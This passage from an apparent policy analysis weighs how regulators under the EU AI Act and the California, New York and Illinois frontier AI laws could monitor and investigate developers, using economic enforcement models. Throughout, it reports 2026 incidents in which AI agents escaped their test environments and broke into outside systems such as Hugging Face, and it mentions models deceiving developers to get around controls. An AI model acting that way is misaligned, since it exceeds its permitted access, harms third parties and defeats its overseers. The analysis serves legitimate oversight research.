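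The companies may also have a legal defence. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover these incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that it does apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the break-ins show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

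The official's argument requires an effect on the EU, which may be one reason the Commission asked where the incidents happened. The argument about risk assessment would cover more cases, because a developer could violate its duty to assess risks even if its agents never escaped. If courts rejected both arguments, the AI Office could have ample access to released models but little power over the internal tests where the 2026 break-ins began.

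### What the AI Office can verify

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If the current safety team divided its time equally among ten frontier developers, each would get fewer than four people, compared with the six METR has at Anthropic.

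An information request leaves much of the work to the developer, so a small office can question many companies at once. It could ask OpenAI and Anthropic about their break-ins in the same week. The shortage of staff matters more when the office has to judge whether the answers are true. In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society and other organisations argue that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

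The implementing regulation allows the Commission to appoint outside experts to test models, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through a procurement procedure. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the model's developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, but they could count against evaluators such as METR that have signed agreements with developers, so the Commission may find it hardest to appoint the organisations that know a company best.

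Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This fits Lando and Shavell's advice to focus a limited staff on some companies. Touzet also argued that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Four months after it gained its powers, the Commission had used only the power to request information.

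No provision obliges the Commission to go further, so the EU faces the commitment problem in the inspection game. The political consequences of acting against American companies may make this problem worse, since Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target them. In the earlier example, if pressure from Washington halved the agency's benefit from catching a violation, the violation rate would double from 5 to 10 percent.

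### State and federal arrangements in the United States

California's SB 53 relies on documents and investigative leads. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and model reports, and review the framework every year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries give officials some routine information about systems that the public cannot see.

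Under California's SB 53, leads come from developers' incident reports, members of the public, and employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, but only the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty, so a serious lead has to get from one agency to the other. SB 53 does not let an official who reads a worrying summary demand a test of the model, whereas the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office that power.

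New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and leaves court action to the attorney general. But it creates a permanent oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office's staff will specialise in frontier developers, so they should be better placed than an emergency agency to notice when a report looks wrong.

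Deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. The EU's come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

| Rules | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
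| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |

A shorter reporting deadline gives officials more time to prevent further harm, but the first report will contain less information. When the clock starts can matter more than how long it runs. If OpenAI's June 27 alert had started a 72-hour clock, officials would have received a report by June 30, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A 15-day clock would have run out on July 12, during the attack. If the clock had started only when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20, either deadline would have been too late to prevent it. An event like the one on June 27 may not count as a reportable incident, so a regulator would probably need another way to see early warnings.

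Illinois's SB 315 adds scheduled monitoring in the form of annual audits from 2028. A draft federal bill would require audits twice a year. Such rules partly solve the commitment problem, because an agency cannot quietly drop the audits once they stop finding violations. It could still neglect to read the audit reports, as the regulator in Gujarat did.

Frequent audits don't have to be very thorough to deter concealment if fines are large. In the ten-developer example, the chance of detection has to reach one-third. An annual audit of every developer would achieve this if it exposed one in three concealments. Two audits a year would each need to expose only 18 percent, if the second were just as likely to catch a concealment that the first had missed. But a developer that fooled the first auditor could probably fool the second in the same way, so each audit would need to expose closer to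 one-third.

Most existing federal arrangements are weaker. The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, so a company can break it without breaking the law. But if a company publicly claimed to follow the accord and did not, it might have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

The FTC has opened an investigation of AI developers. It has strong powers to investigate, since it can compel companies to hand over documents and employees to testify, and its commissioners decide whether to bring a case. It can also order companies to answer questions for a general study of an industry, even if it suspects none of them of wrongdoing. The FTC can therefore combine monitoring and investigation much as the AI Office does. But the ban on deception it enforces covers false claims better than missing safeguards,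 because a developer that did little testing might not have deceived anyone if it also made few promises.

### Supervision

Bank regulators combine monitoring and investigation more closely. The same officials stay in contact with a large bank for years, read its internal records and raise problems with its managers. Wills draws on bank supervision to argue for similar oversight of frontier AI developers, and Bennett proposes dedicated continuous supervision. A supervisor has standing access to a company's information and discretion to act on it, so she can ask questions without waiting for a scheduled audit or a lead.

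In the Hugging Face case, a supervisor with access to OpenAI's security alerts could have asked on June 27 why the test was still running. But OpenAI's own response leaders missed the significance of the agents' message board, and a supervisor might have missed it too. Access would have helped only if the supervisor had the technical skill to recognise the warning.

Supervisors can also investigate at lower cost because they already know a company's staff and systems. If this halved the cost of an investigation in the ten-developer example, from €10 million to €5 million, a mix of monitoring and investigation would be cheaper than monitoring alone as long as false leads affected fewer than 20 percent of compliant developers a year. At €10 million per investigation, the limit is 10 percent.

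The saving matters even more when an agency has made no binding promise to investigate. In the inspection game, an agency would spend €10 million investigating a lead only if the lead was at least 25 percent likely to be true. If a supervisor could settle the same question for €100,000 by reading a log and speaking to two engineers, a likelihood of 0.25 percent would be enough. Many weak leads that an outside agency would ignore would then be worth investigating.

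The teams would be expensive. Six officials at each of ten developers would total 60 people, nearly as many as the 72 in the AI Office's compliance and safety teams combined. If each cost €200,000 a year, the total would be €12 million, almost twice the cost of monitoring alone in the example. Lawmakers could charge developers for the teams, or limit supervision to the companies with the most dangerous models. Limiting supervision would save more, but developers outside the group would still need checks and investigations.

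Capture is a more difficult problem. A supervisor who works beside the same managers for years may become lenient without taking a bribe, because she comes to share their view of which risks matter or hopes to work for the company one day. An agency can move officials between companies and make them wait before they take a job in the industry. But rotation wastes knowledge, because each newcomer has to learn how the company works. An agency could keep a permanent team at each developer and have officials from elsewhere repeat some of its work, as the second auditors did in Gujarat.

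Supervision can also be hard for outsiders to judge. A supervisor may persuade a company to fix a problem without any public record, so nobody else can tell whether the agreement was sensible or too lenient. Companies also have reason to object, since an official with wide discretion can press them to change their plans without ever proving a violation. One remedy is to let supervisors ask questions and request corrections informally but require formal proceedings before any penalty. The EU's rules on preliminary findings, access to evidence and time to reply already provide a model.

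Another drawback is that employees may speak less freely to someone who can punish their company. If a developer expects every frank conversation to become evidence, it will tell its staff to say less, and the supervisor will lose the early warnings she was put there to get. The agency could leave decisions about penalties to a separate team. California and New York already separate the officials who receive reports from those who go to court. However, the handover would be slower because the second team would have to learn the facts from the first.

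### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Such evaluators have much of a supervisor's access but none of its legal powers. METR's team at Anthropic can investigate a suspicious result immediately, but it cannot order Anthropic to stop a test or hand over a document. Anthropic can also end the arrangement.

The AI Office has taken an interest in this approach. In November, it invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", which the European Commission's *Call for participants* defines as employee-like access for independent evaluators to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The questions for the workshop deal with many of the same risks as supervision:

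- Should evaluators see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally?
- How can they widen an assessment if they find something unexpected, and who settles a dispute about it?
- When may a developer delay or redact a report, and how should the report show that something is missing?
- Should individual evaluators rotate, or wait before they take a job with a developer?

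Whether an embedded evaluator can investigate as well as monitor depends largely on whether it has an agreed right to widen its inquiry. With that right at OpenAI, METR could have asked why staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert.

EU law could provide some of the missing power. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can appoint experts and require a developer to give them the same access as its employees. But the Commission has to tie this access to the evaluation of a particular model and set out the conditions of access, so the experts would not have the permanent, general access of a supervisor. The AI Office could also leave everyday monitoring to embedded evaluators and take over when they found signs of a violation.

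This division of labour depends on evaluators being free to contact the regulator. If a confidentiality agreement prevented this, they could not pass on signs of a violation, however good their access was. Embedded evaluators could probably use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but they may hesitate because a team of six cannot stay anonymous for long and the developer decides whether to invite it back. A legal duty to report serious violations would make the decision to report easier, since the developer could not treat a report as a breach of trust.

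## Where AI developers depart from the models' assumptions

The economic models assume that a fine can outweigh whatever a firm gains by breaking the rules. This is probably untrue for the largest AI developers in late 2026, and an agency cannot make up for it by dividing its budget differently between monitoring and investigation. Four other assumptions also fit these companies badly: that a violator can pay for harm afterwards, that violations are easy to recognise, that the agency can tell from a lead how serious a suspected violation is, and that each firm acts as one well-informed person.

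### Fines that are smaller than the gains

An expected penalty cannot exceed the fine itself. If a developer gains more from a violation than the largest fine the law allows, it will violate even when it knows the agency will catch it.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and 3 percent of that is $600 million. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) puts the figure at nearly $70 billion for September 2026, but relies on unnamed sources. If that is right, OpenAI earns $600 million in about three days.

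The American caps are far lower. The table uses the text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Largest fine | Time to earn it at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About $600 million on a turnover of $20 billion | 3 days |
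| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |

Earlier versions of the state laws had higher caps. Amendments to SB 53 cut its cap from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York lowered its caps from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even $30 million is less than four hours of revenue for a company that takes in $70 billion a year.

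The EU cap on fines, 3% of a year's revenue, grows with the company, though with a delay. The cap equals about 11 days of that year's revenue, but a company whose revenue has since grown to three and a half times as much earns the same sum in about three days. If the Commission fined OpenAI in 2027, it would presumably use the turnover for 2026, and the cap would be higher.

Developers do not publish what an early release is worth to them, but a hypothetical example illustrates the scale. If a new model raised revenue of $70 billion a year by 10 percent, releasing it a month early would bring in about $580 million, roughly the EU cap. The profit would be smaller because running the model costs money, but an early release may also win customers who stay for years. A one-in-three chance of a $600 million fine gives an expected penalty of $200 million, which would offset the extra revenue from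 only about ten days of early release.

In the ten-developer example, monitoring alone deterred all three violations for €6.7 million a year when the maximum fine was €600 million. If the maximum were €1 million, close to California's, the agency could deter only incomplete records, and only by checking every developer every year, at a cost of €20 million. No amount of checking or investigating would deter skipped evaluations or concealment. Graduated fines would not help much, because the difference between a $500,000 fine and a $1 million fine is too small to affect which violation a large developer chooses.

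The agency can still stop violations it cannot deter, which Polinsky and Shavell call incapacitation. Their main example is prison, but they note that a business can also lose its right to operate in some field. The restriction should last as long as the harm it prevents is greater than its cost, however likely detection was. If a flawed model causes €30 million of expected harm and provides €20 million of benefits a month, it should stay off the market until the developer has reduced the monthly harm to below €20 million.

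Orders to withdraw a model can also deter violations, because they may cost the developer more than any fine. Suppose a violation earns the developer $600 million, the fine is $600 million, and a withdrawal costs another $600 million in lost business. If the order arrives before the developer has earned anything from the violation, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the order arrives after the developer has collected the whole gain, the chance must be one in two. With the fine alone, detection would have to be certain. Slow investigations therefore weaken deterrence here, but not in the models.

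The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but SB 53 gives California's officials no such power. The attorney general can seek only civil penalties for violations of the safety duties, and only from large developers, which the law defines as those with revenue above $500 million a year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but face no fine under the law if they don't.

The low caps may matter less than they appear to, for three reasons. A court might count each of 200 skipped tests as a separate violation, which would raise California's limit to $200 million. Customers such as hospitals and banks might drop a developer that concealed a dangerous result. Many duties are also cheap to obey, and a $1 million fine may be enough to make a company publish a report that costs $100,000 to write. The state laws are therefore better suited to enforcing paperwork than to stopping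 a developer from releasing a model it should hold back.

### Harm that nobody can pay for afterwards

In the models, a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection makes violators pay, on average, for the damage they do. But SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A large developer could perhaps pay $1 billion, but it could not pay for a pandemic that its model helped somebody to start, and no payment would undo the harm.

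In the models, a check that finds nothing is useful only as a deterrent. When harm is irreversible, a check before release is also useful because it can stop a dangerous model before anybody uses it. Suppose 2 percent of new models have a dangerous flaw, and each flawed model has a 1 percent chance of causing €50 billion of harm. The expected harm from a flawed model is then €500 million. A €2 million check that finds half of the flaws prevents €5 million of harm on average, so it is worth doing even if it deters nobody. If the check were shallower and found only one flaw in ten, it would prevent €1 million of harm on average, and prevention alone would not justify its cost.

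An investigation that begins after a disaster can punish the developer and warn others, but it can't prevent that disaster. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to move money from investigations to checks before release. This reason is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models before release.

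Checks for violations also leave out the risk from models whose developers obey every rule. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a company that meets a safety standard pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it engages in the risky activity too often. They give the example of drivers who comply with emissions rules but drive too much. Suppose a fully tested model still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing €100 billion of harm. A developer that gains €50 million from releasing the model will do so, even though the expected harm to society is €100 million.

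Polinsky and Shavell's remedy is strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes even if it has followed the rules. They consider this advantage more important when the expected harm is greater. But the remedy depends on the company being able to pay. A developer with €20 billion of assets would expect to pay only €20 million in this case, so it would still release the model. To stop the release, a regulator would need the authority to block a model that breaks no rule, which is a larger power than either monitoring or investigation.

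Officials also need leads before harm occurs, but California's reporting rules do not encourage this. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which count only if they cause actual harm. If a thief copies a model's weights, for example, the developer has to report the theft as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm. Officials will therefore learn of fewer near misses, which could help them prevent a disaster.

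Checks before release delay useful models and can miss dangers that appear only when millions of people use a system. They also come too late for models that a company already uses internally, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. An agency should therefore reserve some investigators for near misses, since the first incident involving a model is often smaller than the worst one the model could cause.

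### Duties that nobody can state precisely

The models mostly assume that an agency can tell whether a firm has complied if it looks closely enough. With AI safety duties, compliance often remains unclear even after a close look. Under SB 53, a developer must comply with its own safety framework and must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about doing so. Suppose a framework promises "appropriate" testing before every major release. The developer usually tests for two weeks, but this time it tests for two days because the new model resembles the last one. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether it has broken its promise.

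Officials applying vague duties will fine some developers that complied and let off some that did not, and both errors weaken deterrence. Suppose that under a clear duty, a guilty developer escapes a fine 5 percent of the time after detection, and an innocent one is fined 1 percent of the time. Fines then keep 94 percent of their deterrent effect. If a vague duty raises these rates to 50 percent and 20 percent, fines keep only 30 percent.

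In the ten-developer example, the agency would then have to check developers at a rate of 11 percent instead of 3.3 percent to deter skipped evaluations. It could not deter concealment even by examining every developer every year, because the effective penalty would be 0.30 × €600 million = €180 million, less than the €200 million gain.

If a framework says only that testing must be "appropriate", an official cannot check a test report against it, but an investigator can at least find out whether the managers thought that two days were enough. Vague duties therefore shift work from document checks to inquiries, which take more resources, and make those inquiries fail more often. Vague duties also produce more false leads, because an employee who sincerely believes that two days were too few may report a manager who did nothing unlawful.

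A developer also has a reason to keep its framework vague. Running only four tests after promising five named ones is an obvious violation, but a developer that promised only "appropriate testing" could defend almost any choice of tests. A duty to follow one's own framework therefore rewards a company for promising little, unless the law also sets minimum contents for the framework.

To protect honest companies from wrongful fines, California and Illinois exempt statements made in good faith from their bans on misleading statements. California also requires the statement to have been reasonable. Whether such an exemption strengthens deterrence depends on how many guilty developers it also protects. Suppose that without it, guilty developers escape a fine 20 percent of the time and innocent ones are fined 10 percent of the time. Deterrence depends on the gap between the two groups' chances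 of being fined, which is 70 percentage points. If the exemption cuts wrongful fines to 2 percent and raises escapes to 25 percent, the gap grows to 73 points. If escapes rise to 40 percent instead, it shrinks to 58.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a duty applies, as in the dispute over whether the EU AI Act's research exemption covers the 2026 break-ins. Until a court settles that dispute, a developer will discount any penalty for what happens in its internal tests. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the exemption covers those tests, the expected penalty is half what it would otherwise be, however good the evidence is.

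Early cases can therefore be worth more than the fines they bring in, because a reasoned decision shows every developer which conduct breaks the law. Polinsky and Shavell observe that settlements save both sides the cost of a trial but make it harder for courts to develop the law through precedents. An agency with a new and vague statute should probably take some of its first cases to a decision, even if the developer offers to settle.

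Clearer rules are not always better, however. Polinsky and Shavell describe a factory that has to install a scrubber to clean its smoke. Officials can easily see whether the scrubber is installed but not whether it is maintained, so a rule that covers only installation gives the factory too little reason to maintain it. A precise rule for AI developers could fail in the same way if it counted tests and ignored their quality. Vague rules can also make companies more careful. A developer that fears a wrongful fine may test for three weeks when two would satisfy the law. Polinsky and Shavell find that firms take this kind of excess care under fairly general conditions when they can vary how careful they are and officials measure their care imperfectly. Excess care is less likely when the largest fine is $1 million.

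### Small signs of serious failures

Under Mookherjee and Png's rule, an agency leaves small violations to routine checks and investigates leads about serious ones. This works only if the agency can tell from a lead how serious the suspected violation is. In AI development, a small anomaly may be the only early sign of a serious failure. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test after the June 27 alert, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

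In the ten-developer example, the agency had to investigate 62 percent of leads about concealment. Suppose only 40 percent of these leads look serious, while the rest look like poor record-keeping. If the agency investigates every serious-looking lead and ignores the others, its chance of catching a concealment is 23 percent, short of the required 33 percent. To reach 33 percent, it must also investigate 37 percent of the others.

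Trivial-looking leads are common at companies that have concealed nothing. If each compliant developer attracts three a year, the agency would open about 11 extra investigations annually, at a cost of more than €100 million. It would do better to ignore these leads and raise its monitoring rate from 3.3 to 16.7 percent, at a monitoring cost of €3.3 million a year. These figures are the same as when only 20 percent of concealments produce any lead, because a lead whose importance nobody can recognise is of no more use to the agency than no lead at all.

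Screening trivial-looking leads would cost less than extra monitoring if a specialist could always tell, after a few days' work costing €100,000 per lead, whether a concealment lay behind one. Screening 37 percent of these leads would cost about €1.1 million a year. Together with €0.67 million for routine checks, that is a little over half the cost of the extra monitoring. With either approach, the agency would also have to investigate the leads that look serious.

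When screening leads, the agency should pick some at random. A developer that knows officials ignore certain kinds of anomaly can try to make a serious violation resemble them, for instance by recording a concealed result as a software fault. Random selection would make this riskier for the developer. The agency would also learn how often anomalies that look minor turn out to be serious, which it could not learn from cases it chose because they looked bad.

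An agency can screen only the reports it receives. Under SB 53, the developer first decides whether an event is serious enough to report, and its staff may misjudge this, as OpenAI's staff did. Requiring developers to report every anomaly would avoid this problem, but it might bury the few important reports among thousands of others. Officials could instead ask for periodic counts of minor events, by type, and look into sudden increases. One agent finding an unapproved route to the internet may mean little, but thirty such cases in a month suggest a weakness in the developer's controls, even if each seems harmless on its own.

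### Companies that do not decide as one person

A fine on a company deters a violation only if it affects the people who would commit it. Suppose a manager will receive a €500,000 bonus if a model is released on time, and she can meet the deadline only by concealing a dangerous result. The agency has a one-in-three chance of catching the concealment. If it does, the company pays €600 million and she loses a job worth €900,000 to her. She expects to lose €300,000 and gain €500,000, so she conceals the result, and she would do the same if the company's fine were doubled. The company as a whole would have complied, because its expected fine of €200 million is at least as large as its gain from concealment.

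Polinsky and Shavell reply that a company facing a large enough fine will change its contracts and supervise its staff more closely. It could, for example, delay the manager's bonus for two years and cancel it if a concealment was discovered. Fining the manager directly would be less effective, because she cannot pay much and the company might reimburse her. Personal criminal liability might deter her, but it requires proof of what she knew, which routine document checks seldom provide. Divided companies are therefore a reason to spend more on investigation.

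Some employees may want the company to comply when their managers do not, which makes employees' reports more valuable. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to see a concealed result has to rely on an older, more general state law. According to the Assembly's analysis, the amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although an outside tester might be the first to notice that a company had changed a result.

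SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these employees. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them. This could help senior managers discover violations they would want to stop. But a quarterly summary that mentioned the June 27 alert could easily have arrived after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Violations that nobody chose

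In the 2026 break-ins, nobody at the companies is known to have decided that the agents should attack outside systems. A fine can only influence how much a developer spends on preventing such behaviour, because it does not deter an AI agent that pursues a task without regard to its developer's finances.

In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of accidents, a firm chooses the level of precaution that minimises the cost of the precaution plus the expected penalty. In an invented example, each break-in by a developer's agents causes €2 billion of harm and carries a one-in-three chance of a €600 million fine for the developer.

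| Annual spending on containment | Chance of a break-in per year | Expected annual cost to the developer | Expected annual cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | €40 million | €400 million |
| €10 million | 5% | €20 million | €110 million |
| €40 million | 2% | €44 million | €80 million |

The developer spends €10 million, although society would be better off if it spent €40 million. Ten such developers would cause one break-in every two years on average. The expected penalty per break-in would have to exceed €1 billion to make them spend more, but the maximum fine is €600 million. The models' central result, that the right mix of checks and investigations deters every violation, therefore does not hold for these developers, even though they are rational and know the odds.

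An agency could get closer to the best outcome by checking the precautions directly. If the law required containment worth €40 million and officials checked for it every year, a fine of just over €24 million would be enough, because a developer saves €24 million by spending only €10 million. Accidental violations are therefore a strong argument for monitoring, provided that officials can tell good containment from expensive but useless equipment.

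Investigators still have to find out why an accident happened. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer only for an infringement committed "intentionally or negligently", so after a break-in the most important evidence is what the staff knew about the weaknesses and what they did about them. An inquiry that reconstructs only what the agents did, as METR's did at OpenAI, would not be enough to support a fine. A person may well have made a decision along the way, such as letting a test continue after a warning.

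### Developers that have to guess the odds

Even managers who want to weigh the expected penalty may not know how good the agency is at finding violations. *Audits as Signals* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) studies firms that report on their own conduct to an enforcer that audits some of the reports. The firms do not know whether they face a strong enforcer, which discovers every false report it audits, or a weak one, which discovers none.

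An agency has to monitor more when firms doubt its skill. In one numerical example, a firm owes 11 if it has something to declare, such as high emissions, and 5 if it does not, so a false report saves it 6. If an audit exposes the lie, the firm pays the 11 it owed and a penalty of 6.5. An agency known to be strong has to audit 48 percent of the firms that report nothing to declare to keep firms honest. If firms think there is a 20 percent chance that the agency is weak, it has to audit 60 percent.

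The information requests that the EU's AI Office had sent by early December 2026 gave developers little evidence of how well it could verify their answers. If an investigation exposed a carefully hidden violation, developers would take the office's routine checks more seriously too. The office therefore has a reason to open a few difficult cases early, beyond what each case achieves by itself.

A weak agency may prefer to keep developers unsure how well it can audit them. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that bank regulators who cannot match the banks' resources might still obtain honest reports, as long as the banks think an audit could expose them. The same uncertainty could help an AI regulator for a while. But Kotowski and colleagues also note that a large company that is audited often may learn how good the audits are. An agency that examined the same ten developers every year could hardly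 hide its weaknesses for long.

They also find that raising the penalty can make firms less honest. If the maximum penalty in their example is above 6.5, a strong enforcer can earn more by auditing less and collecting penalties from the firms it catches. Weak enforcers sometimes imitate it, so firms can no longer tell the two apart, and some firms lie. This result assumes that enforcers want to maximise revenue, which may not be true of an AI safety agency. The caps on penalties in American state laws create the opposite problem. If the penalty in the example were only 1, even an enforcer known to be strong would have to audit 86 percent of low reports.

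Uncertainty about skill also makes it hard for lawmakers to judge the agency. If audits find no violations, developers may be honest because they fear a strong agency, or a weak agency may be missing the violations. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that effective oversight of an enforcer may require direct information on compliance. For AI developers, a legislature could pay a separate team to examine a few randomly chosen release decisions in depth each year and compare its findings with the agency's.
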